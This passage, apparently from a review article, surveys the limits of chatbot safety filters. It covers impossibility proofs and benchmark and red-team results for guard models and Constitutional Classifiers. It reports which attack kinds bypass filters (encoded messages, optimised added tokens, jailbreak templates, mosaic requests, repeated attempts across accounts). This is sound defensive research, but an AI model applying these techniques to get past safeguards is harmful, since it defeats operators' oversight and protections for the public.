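*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, states more prominently that the input result depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. But it also concludes that the resources spent on safety "must match or exceed" those spent on capability. That doesn't follow from the proof, which shows that weaker outside filters fail for some models, but not how much computing power would be enough or that any particular chatbot needs that much. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show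 That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results even more, since the theorems cover only outside filters and models constructed to defeat them.

### Answers whose harm is hard to recognise

An output filter has more information than an input filter because it can examine both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that this isn't always enough. For any model with sufficiently varied output, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the first model's answers are harmless, the second model's are harmful, and no efficient filter can tell them apart. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

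The theorem's measure of harm represents what would happen in the world if somebody acted on the answer, and computing it can take far longer than the filter has. The proof also constructs this measure, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes clear by restating the theorem in a different notation. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a definition of harm that an operator has fixed in advance and a competent reader can check, such as "contains instructions for making a bomb". Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Chatbot filters mostly look for more obvious kinds of harm, so this theorem probably matters less to them than the one about input filters.

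### Detecting an alteration instead of seeing through it

A developer who can't make a classifier label altered inputs correctly might instead try to detect and reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is, in one important sense, no easier than correct classification.

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From such a detector, he builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

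1. Run the detector, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved x by 4. The search covers every input within 4 of the altered one. It is sure to find an input the detector accepts, because x is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from x, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. A detector that is robust at distance 8 therefore yields a classifier that is robust at distance 4. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

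The search would take impossibly long with a real neural network, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists. But the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust image classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. An impressive detector should therefore be about as surprising as an impressive classifier at half the distance.

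Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues had claimed 75% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45. The best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr blames weak testing, since most of the developers had tried only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already found that many detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Where developers could prove their results mathematically, the numbers fitted Tramèr's rule closely. Guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier at a pixel limit of 4 out of 255, and 37% for a detector at a limit of 8.

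The argument extends to an input filter, which only blocks or passes messages. Suppose a filter passes the original harmless messages and blocks every version of the harmful ones within distance ε. A slower classifier can then call a message harmless if the filter would pass at least one message within ε/2 of it, and harmful otherwise. If a harmless message is altered by up to ε/2, its original is still in range and passes, so the classifier calls the altered message harmless. Any message within ε/2 of a similarly altered harmful message is within ε of the harmful original, so the filter blocks it, and the classifier calls the altered message harmful. A developer who claims that a filter stops every rewording up to some distance is therefore also claiming, in effect, to have solved the two-sided problem at half that distance.

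The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance going through a third. For text, the number of changed words satisfies this, but a score for similarity of meaning may not. The result covers worst-case alterations of typical inputs, so it doesn't establish how well a detector catches careless attackers.

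### Undecidable policies

Some users ask a chatbot to write or follow a program, and whether a program is harmful depends on what it does. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem (1953), which proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and delete a user's files only if the calculation finishes. To classify it, a filter has to determine whether the calculation will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program. This problem affects both input and output filters.

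Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real chatbots, because messages have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on all programs that would ever take a harmful action doesn't, and every filter for that ban misjudges infinitely many texts. If answers have a maximum length, however, the forbidden texts form a finite list, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be hard to find.

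A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and rarely blocks permitted ones. This filter passes only the texts on a long enough approved list, so the result proves that such a filter exists but doesn't provide a way to build one.

The same limit applies to AI agents, which run programs themselves. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail between an agent and a computer can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it sees every action and can stop it, because it doesn't have to predict anything. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm is in the text a chatbot gives its user.

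Glukhov and colleagues also have a proof for answers of limited length. Suppose that a user can get the model to recode its answer in any reversible way, and the filter has no information about which way was used. If the possible answers are A, B, C and D, and the policy forbids only D, then A might be a recoded D, and so might B or C. If a recoded D is as unacceptable as D itself, the filter has to forbid everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any recoding without mistakes and that the user can reverse it. It also treats the mere possibility that an answer is a recoded D as enough reason to forbid it, whereas a real filter can take into account how likely that is. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't cover a filter that examines the prompt and the answer together.

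### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A user can also request parts that are harmless by themselves, in separate conversations, and combine them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. They are a problem even for a filter that classifies every message correctly, because the messages don't show what the parts are for.

The user has to know how to divide the task and combine the results, and someone who knows that may not need much help. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that supplies only single letters, from which users learn nothing new because they must already know the text to put the letters in order. But they also argue that a sufficiently capable model with only two permitted answers could convey any text one bit at a time, if the input filter allowed the instructions. At eight bits per character, 1,000 characters would take 8,000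 exchanges, which an operator might well notice. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, rather than relying on a better classifier.

### What the proofs leave to measurement

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some prompt will defeat any finite set of guardrails. This claim can only apply to systems that still answer a wide range of requests, since a filter that blocks every message would also block that prompt. *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the proof does not show attackers how to find the prompt. Vassilev's practical goal is to use constant testing and updates to make the search require more resources than attackers have.

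Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state how many errors it tolerates, under what pattern of use and against what kind of attacker. The attacker matters because a low average error rate can hide a serious problem. If a share α of all uses are attacks, a share σ of attacks succeed, and each success does damage of at least λ, then

expected damage per use ≥ α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, a service with ten million uses a day gives 100 harmful answers a day, no matter how rarely its filter makes mistakes on ordinary messages. None of the theorems gives the attack success rate σ for a real chatbot, because σ depends on the model, the filter and how hard the attacker tries.

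## Tests of guard models with fixed and adaptive attacks

A filter's measured failure rate depends on who picks the test messages. A fixed test runs the filter on a list of prompts written beforehand. In an adaptive test, an attacker targets one particular filter, looks at the results and tries again. The same guard model can look reliable in one kind of test and unreliable in the other.

### Public prompts and new ones

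In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. About 1,300 came from public collections: harmful requests, jailbreaks that users had shared online, and 500 ordinary conversation prompts. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and many of them present a request as business or research. A guard should block 135 of these and allow the other ten.

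The best guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of all prompts correctly. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports that all guards did worse on the new prompts and treats this gap as the study's main finding.

The comparison is flawed, though, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would drop on the new set even if it handled harmful prompts equally well in both sets.

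Young's totals are detailed enough to separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the new prompts correctly. At most ten of those could have been harmless, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. Subtracting these from all the harmful prompts it flagged shows that it caught 90–91% of the 800 in the public set. The last two columns of the table give both ranges for five guards.

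| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

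The drop is therefore real for the three most accurate guards, which missed at least half of the new harmful prompts. The other two show no clear drop. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, and its apparent fall of 26 points comes from the harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and blocked 25.7% of the harmless ones, so Young's suggestion that its small gap may make it a better choice for real use seems wrong.

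The sample of new prompts is also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and Young acknowledges writing them in styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some labels are debatable. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), and a filter that lets it through has arguably made no mistake.

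Young's accuracy figures also count a reply as wrong when it contains no verdict. Granite Guardian 3.2 classified 49.9% of the harmful prompts correctly but let only 12.5% through. The remaining 37.6% seem to be replies that Young's program couldn't read as either "safe" or "unsafe". Some guards answered the prompt as a chatbot would, including Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1% of cases and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard in 13.6%. Young considers this especially dangerous because the guard itself writes harmful text. With an ordinary input filter, the user would never see that text, so the practical risk depends on whether the operator's program blocks or passes a message when it finds no verdict.

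### Whether the guards had seen the test

One explanation for the drop is training-data contamination, where a model's training data includes the test prompts or close copies of them. The model may then flag the prompts because they match its training data, not because it detects that they are harmful. This is plausible for public jailbreaks, which any developer can collect from the internet. But Young concedes that the results can't prove contamination, because the new prompts may be harder or of a kind the guards had rarely encountered.

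A better test keeps the request and the trick the same and changes only the wording. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) did this with a published role-play attack in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. It was part of a larger study of 13 guard models and a general-purpose model tried with two sets of instructions. They used 100 plainly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones.

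IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged all 100 unsafe requests when they came inside the original role-play template, but it also flagged every safe request in that template. When the template was rewritten, the guard missed between 55 and 98 of the unsafe requests, depending on the scene. Apparently, it had learned to recognise the template, and the request inside had little effect on its output.

Other guards also got worse, including some that had already done badly on the original. The first Llama Guard missed 80% of the requests in the most effective original scene and all of them after the rewrite. The new wording may therefore be a stronger attack, so the false alarms on safe requests are better evidence of memorisation than the extra misses.

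Training a filter on known attacks is useful because many people who try to get past it will copy an attack they found online. But once a filter has been trained on published attacks, a high score on them is little evidence of how well it will block new ones.

### What plain requests leave out

Filters appear most effective against undisguised requests. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested Jev as an input filter for a small open chatbot. Without a filter, the chatbot answered 349 of the 520 blunt harmful requests in AdvBench. With Jev at a threshold of 0.5, it answered two. On the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest, the number of answers fell from 178 to 15. But the number of harmless XSTest questions that went unanswered rose from three to 27 out of 250.

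The chatbot still answered 0.4% of the harmful requests from AdvBench and 7.5% of those from XSTest. Cognetti and Krishnamachari could cut the number of unanswered harmless questions to ten by raising the threshold to 0.765, but the chatbot then answered 14.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions. They also used part of the data to choose a threshold that would leave at most 10% of harmless questions unanswered, but it left 14% unanswered on the rest.

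These figures apply to people who openly state what they want. Someone trying to get past the filter will look for the wording it handles worst, and an average over a benchmark's ordinary wordings can't show how badly the filter performs on that one.

Bassani and Sanchez's results show the difference, because every row uses the same 100 unsafe requests. The table shows the share of these requests that each of four guards missed. MD-Judge is an academic guard model, and ShieldGemma is Google's. "Best" means a request counts as missed if at least one variant got past the guard.

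| Form of the request | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | MD-Judge | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 0% | 3% | 28% |
| Misspelled keywords, best of five kinds | 20% | 2% | 47% | 48% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | 7% | 39% | 49% |
| Published jailbreak templates, average | 10% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Published jailbreak templates, best of 84 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| One added token, optimised against the guard | 54% | 32% | 78% | 61% |
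| Four added tokens, optimised against the guard | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |

Llama Guard 3 8B matters most here because it accounted for more than half of all guard-model downloads in early 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It missed only one plain request, but every request got past it in at least one published template. Its 1% miss rate on plain requests is also hard to reconcile with Young's results, in which it flagged barely a fifth of the harmful prompts. Most of Young's harmful prompts were jailbreaks, but that does not seem to explain the gap, since the guard caught 90% of the template versions in this study. The instructions that came with each prompt may explain part of it. Young found that changing them raised the accuracy of the smaller ShieldGemma from 48.6% to 69.3%, although Qwen3Guard's accuracy hardly changed.

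MD-Judge and Granite Guardian seem almost immune to the templates, but this is because they often flag the templates themselves. MD-Judge flagged 89% of safe requests inside the same templates, and Granite Guardian flagged 53%. This may be partly justified, because some templates are suspicious whatever they contain. Granite Guardian's flagging of safe requests with typing errors is harder to justify. It flagged between 7% and 27% of them, depending on the type of error, compared with 1% of the same requests without errors. People who type badly or write in a second language would presumably be wrongly flagged more often than others.

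The guards failed most clearly on encoded messages. For 12 of the 15 models, at least one of three simple codes got every unsafe request through. Large chatbots can often read such codes, but the guards either failed to decode them or flagged safe and unsafe messages alike. Ball and colleagues' proof relies on the same kind of gap between a model and a weaker filter, though these tests revealed one without cryptography.

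None of these tests included a chatbot, so the table shows only what got past the guard, not how a chatbot would respond. Bassani and Sanchez stress this limitation. A misspelled or indirect request may be easy for a chatbot to follow, but four odd tokens at the end of a message could change its answer.

### Passing the filter and getting an answer

In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed more than a dozen defences in front of a chatbot, Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, and tested them with six kinds of attack. PromptGuard let through none of the handwritten jailbreaks and none of the attacks that spread a request over several messages, but it let through all of the harmful requests in other languages. WildGuard let through 3.3% of the handwritten jailbreaks, 80.6% of the requests in other languages and 96.2% of the multi-message attacks. An overall detection rate for either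 filter would therefore depend mostly on how many prompts of each kind the testers included.

PromptGuard's record is especially odd compared with its results in a test by Xin and colleagues, where it flagged every prompt, harmful or not. The two groups may have used different versions or thresholds. Another filter, QGuard, let no attack through, but it also blocked nearly all harmless prompts.

In the same experiment, Llama Guard as the input filter let through 70% of the attack prompts on average, but only 9.2% of the attacks produced a harmful answer. Without any defence, the rate was 10.0% because the chatbot itself refused the other attacks. The filter therefore lowered the rate by less than one percentage point.

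Zhang and colleagues' own guard did far better than the others. It let through 2.5% of the attack prompts, and 0.1% of the attacks succeeded. It also let nothing through when tested against a search program that could adapt to it. These are good results, but the guard's developers also designed the tests, and defences that looked this strong have often proved weaker when other people attacked them.

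### When the attacker can adapt

The added tokens in Bassani and Sanchez's table are a simple example of an adaptive attack. The researchers had each guard's weights and used its gradients to choose tokens that would lower its score. On average across all 15 models, the guards missed 7% of unsafe requests with no added tokens, 44.5% with one, 78% with two and 96% with four.

A guard's score on plain requests poorly predicted how well it withstood an added token. The first Llama Guard missed 14% of plain requests and 42% of those with one added token. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 1% of plain requests but 54% of those with one added token.

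This attack uses the same information that AdvGAN's generator uses during training, but it runs a new search for each target instead of training a network to produce the changes. It also needs the guard's weights, which an outsider doesn't have for a private filter.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, mostly gave their attackers less access. They adapted an attack to each of 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks raised the rates above 90% for most of the 12.

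Four of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested were filters. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fairly small classifiers that their developers built from BERT and trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. The fourth was Google's Model Armor, whose design is private. The attacker was a program in which a language model kept proposing new text, guided by the filter's verdict and confidence score on earlier proposals. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. They add that combining several filters did not solve the problem.

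These filters were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant carries out tasks with tools such as email and a calendar, and an attacker plants instructions in the data that the assistant reads. The filters had to detect these planted instructions rather than harmful requests. Planted text may look harmless. An instruction to delete a certain file, for example, is an attack only because the user never asked for it, and a filter that sees the text without that context has little evidence of an attack. A request for help with making a weapon is harmful in itself, so a filter for harmful requests probably has the easier task. The results therefore don't show that an attacker can get nine out of ten harmful requests past a chatbot's input filter.

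The attacking program also had access to the filter's confidence scores, which a private chatbot filter would normally hide. Hiding them should slow an attacker down, though Hu and Tan's malware generator worked with only verdicts.

People did at least as well as the program. Nasr and colleagues ran a red-teaming competition, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge and produced 123 successful attacks on the filters even in the strictest setting. On a selected group of challenges, their combined success rate was 100%, compared with 69% for the program. A challenge counted as beaten once any of several hundred people had beaten it, so a typical participant's success rate would not be 100%. Participants could also watch the assistant's steps as it worked, while chatbot users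 have no such view of a filter.

For images, a short program that follows gradients finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found that people do better. They consider gradient methods for text still unreliable, used one against only a single defence, and recommend attacks that work on the text directly. Bassani and Sanchez's results are compatible with this because their attack had to change only the guard's verdict. An attack on a whole system must also get the model to do something specific, and a few tokens that fool the guard may not help with that.

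Some research still uses attackers that learn, however. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking language model on the results of its own attempts. They report that, with an input filter active during training, the model kept its advantage over an attacker that did not learn.

An attacker of this kind resembles AdvGAN in that training adjusts the weights of the network that produces the attack, based on the target's reactions, but most of the rest is different. AdvGAN's generator learns from gradients and can then alter any number of new images, each in one pass. The language model learns from scores for finished texts, as Wong's spam generator did, and starts training afresh for each harmful request, so earlier training saves little work on later requests. It also has no discriminator. A pretrained language model already writes fluent text, and its reward depends on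 the chatbot's answer, so a message that the chatbot can't understand gets very little reward. This solves the main problem with the film-review generators, which didn't have to satisfy a second system.

### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try more than once. If a filter lets through a share p of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

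1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

| Share of attempts stopped | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each extra nine in the filter's success rate, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of getting through. A patient attacker can offset this improvement by making the extra attempts.

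An attack fully succeeds only if the chatbot also gives a useful answer. If a filter blocks 99% of attacks and the chatbot gives a useful answer to half of those that pass, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of full success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 39%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. In Bassani and Sanchez's data, Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 10% of requests in each of the 84 published templates. If the misses were independent, almost every request would get through in at least one template, and every request did. In the five versions of the role-play attack, the guard missed 4%, 1%, 15%, 8% and 11% of requests. If those misses were independent, 34% of requests would get through in at least one version, but only 15% did, the same as for the most successful version alone. The five versions shared one idea, so a request that failed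 in the most successful version failed in the others too. The 84 templates were far more varied. An attacker therefore gains much more from a new idea than from another version of an old one, and 100 near-copies of a message may be worth only a few independent attempts.

Limiting the number of messages slows an attack but doesn't change the odds of any single attempt. At ten attempts a day, 100 attempts take ten days. Bans force the attacker to use more accounts. If an operator closes an account after five blocked messages, and the filter blocks 99% of attempts, the chance of getting anything through before the ban is about 5%, and an attacker who wants the full 100 attempts needs 20 accounts. How serious an obstacle that is depends on how hard the operator makes it to open a new account.

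The operator can't make the ban too strict, because innocent users also trigger the filter. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day through a filter with a 1% false positive rate would be blocked five times in about 25 days. A sensible rule would count only blocks within a short period, or give more weight to messages with very high scores.

Neither measure affects work the attacker does elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues mention that a standard gradient attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one short piece of text. Any operator should notice that much traffic from a single user, so an attack on this scale practically has to run on a local model. The limits then apply only to the last stage, when the attacker tries the finished messages on the real service, and success depends on how well those messages transfer from the local model.

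### Choosing a test for the question

A fixed test needs few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it is the natural way to measure false positives or check whether an update has made a filter worse. It can also expose a bad filter, since a filter that misses blunt requests is very unlikely to stop a determined attacker. But it can't establish an upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve, and its results become less informative once the prompts are public.

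A successful adaptive attack proves that someone with the same access and number of attempts can exploit a weakness. If that access includes the full weights, the attack may be far beyond what a chatbot user could do. A failed attack proves even less about safety, because the next attacker may have a better idea. Nasr and colleagues believe testing can never prove a defence robust, but they still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some of the less skilled attackers.

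To estimate the risk from outsiders, a test would have to give attackers only what an ordinary user sees, limit their attempts as the real service does, and count an attack as successful only if it produces a harmful answer that is useful to the attacker. It would also have to report the false positive rate at the same threshold.

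## Experiments on making filters harder to fool

Training a filter on attacks makes it better at stopping those attacks and, to a lesser extent, new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has improved its filters further by applying them to the chatbot's answer and internal activity as well as the user's message. Most of the evidence comes from the filters' developers, though Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack its system.

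### Training on an attacker's output

Xiao and colleagues proposed AdvGAN partly as a fast way to generate examples for adversarial training, and adversarially trained image models resisted most of its attacks.

Ren and colleagues tried the same thing with their film-review generator. They added 4,000 generated reviews to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and 8,000 to IMDB's, and kept another 1,000 and 2,000, respectively, for testing. Accuracy on the generated test reviews rose from zero to over 90%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. Generating reviews from scratch was useful because real reviews were scarce. Rotten Tomatoes has only about 8,000 training reviews to alter, and getting enough adversarial examples from them meant pushing the generator harder, which made the text less natural.

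But the test reviews came from the same generator as the training reviews, so the classifier may have learned only patterns specific to that generator. Hu and Tan let the attacker adapt to the defense. They retrained a random forest malware detector on MalGAN's output until it caught 100% of the altered programs. They then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and detection fell to zero within one pass through the training data. They repeated this cycle ten times with the same result.

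These results are compatible, because Ren and colleagues tested an attacker that did not change. But Hu and Tan gave their attacker a large advantage by assuming that malware authors could get a copy of every updated detector. That assumption is realistic for antivirus software or for a guard model with published weights. Against a private chatbot filter, a pass of that size could require sending tens of thousands of suspicious messages after every update. The detector also had far less information than a guard model gets from a message.

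### Training a guard and an attacker together

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, built the attacker's response into the training of a guard model. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and repeated four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts already labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Have an attacking program disguise each prompt, stopping as soon as the guard gives the wrong label. If every attempt fails, keep the last one.
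3. Train the guard on both the disguised prompt and the original, using the original's label for both.
4. Update the attacking program with what worked and what failed.

The guard's loss for each prompt is

loss = error on the disguised prompt + λ × error on the original prompt

Qi and colleagues set λ to 1, so plain requests counted as much as disguised ones. Their attacker is a collection of disguises that grew to 200 by the end, whereas AdvGAN's generator is a network trained with gradients.

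The harmless training prompts had to be disguised too. If only harmful prompts had disguises, the guard could learn to treat any disguise as a sign of harm, much as Granite Guardian had flagged every safe request inside a familiar role-play template. The finished guard, DARWIN-Guard, let through 98.8% of PIQA, a set of everyday questions about physical objects. It let through 81.5% when trained without disguised harmless prompts, and 58.2% when trained with no harmless prompts at all. Both of those versions caught more harmful prompts than the finished guard, so a test without harmless prompts would have ranked them higher.

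The table compares ways of training the guard by the share of harmful prompts they caught, averaged over nine public benchmarks.

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, without the extra training | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks from a fixed collection of 100 disguises | 90.3% |
| New attacks from a fixed collection of 200 disguises | 92.5% |
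| Growing collection, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| Full method | 95.0% |

About half of the ten-point gain came from ordinary adversarial training on a fixed set of attacks, and the rest came from updating the attacker as the guard changed.

The 95% probably overstates how well the guard would do against new attacks. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of public harmful prompts in Young's test but missed about two-thirds of the new ones. Qi and colleagues' tests with types of attack left out of training are more informative. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard, 26% against the final version, and 49% against a guard trained on a fixed collection of 50 disguises. The guard therefore learned something general about disguised requests, but about a quarter of the unfamiliar attacks still worked.

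Later guards also resisted earlier attackers, so progress was not lost in each round as it had been with malware. However, an attacker with 150 disguises succeeded 84% of the time against an outdated guard from the stage when the collection held only 50.

DARWIN-Guard still wrongly flags some harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It let through 97.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, but only 80% of the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors, another difficult set. YuFeng-XGuard, the guard with the next-highest detection rate, let through 59% of those JBB-Behaviors prompts.

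### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, are trained on data generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each topic. Other programs translate and paraphrase them and apply known jailbreak styles, so the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. When a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new training data.

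The permitted topics give the classifier examples close to the forbidden ones, which helps it avoid blocking harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues also trained it on a large pool of ordinary messages.

One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a final check. During training, the output classifier's score gradually becomes the highest estimate so far. This matches actual use, where a later low estimate can't restore an answer that the system has already stopped.

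For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

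The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. Such a method matters because someone without expertise would need reliable answers at many stages of a dangerous project. If each of ten stages independently had a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues make a similar calculation, taking the 60% from their most successful participant, but stress that it is only illustrative. The stages may not be independent, and an attacker can keep trying at each one.

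None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even across several reports.

In most of the best reports, attackers made the questions sound more innocent or got very long answers that happened to score points with the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report appeared to have answers to every question, but the attacker had exploited a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

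This version would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also took a lot of compute to run, since it was built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it protected. The theorem about weak input filters would not cover a filter that large.

To measure what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts with different protections.

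| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Safety training only | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even on a model that would answer anything, only 16% of the prompts worked. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the red teamers had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers no longer contained what they wanted. The input classifier cut the success rate by a factor of seven, whereas Llama Guard had barely lowered the success rate in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the remaining successful attacks.

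A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It was practical to use but did not go through the same human test. It cut the success rate of 5,681 automatically generated attacks, which used techniques absent from the training data, from 86% to below 5%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the chatbot rose by 23.7%.

The 0.38-point rise applies to a filter for chemical weapons alone. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full set of weapons topics, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of harmless messages.

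### Reading the whole exchange

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further tests had shown that attackers could scatter a request through a long message or have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the question. These disguises made the model less capable. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference is worrying because it suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

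The successor uses an exchange classifier, which reads the user's message first and then keeps checking the answer together with that message. It can recognise a coded answer because it still has access to the message that set up the code.

Having a larger model check every answer raised the cost of filtering by 50%. Sharma and colleagues reduced it again by putting a cheaper classifier in front. This first stage reads everything but only decides which exchanges need a closer look, so its false alarms cost computing time without blocking anyone. Suppose that the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, and that the first costs a third as much and passes on 10% of the traffic. The average cost is

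1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, matching the share Sharma and colleagues report. Any further reduction therefore had to come mainly from the first stage.

### Probes on the model's activations

A linear probe calculates its score in the same way as a linear filter, but from the chatbot's own activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token:

z = w · a + b

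Here a is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned, and z is the harmfulness score. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier takes eight billion, about 21,000 times as many.

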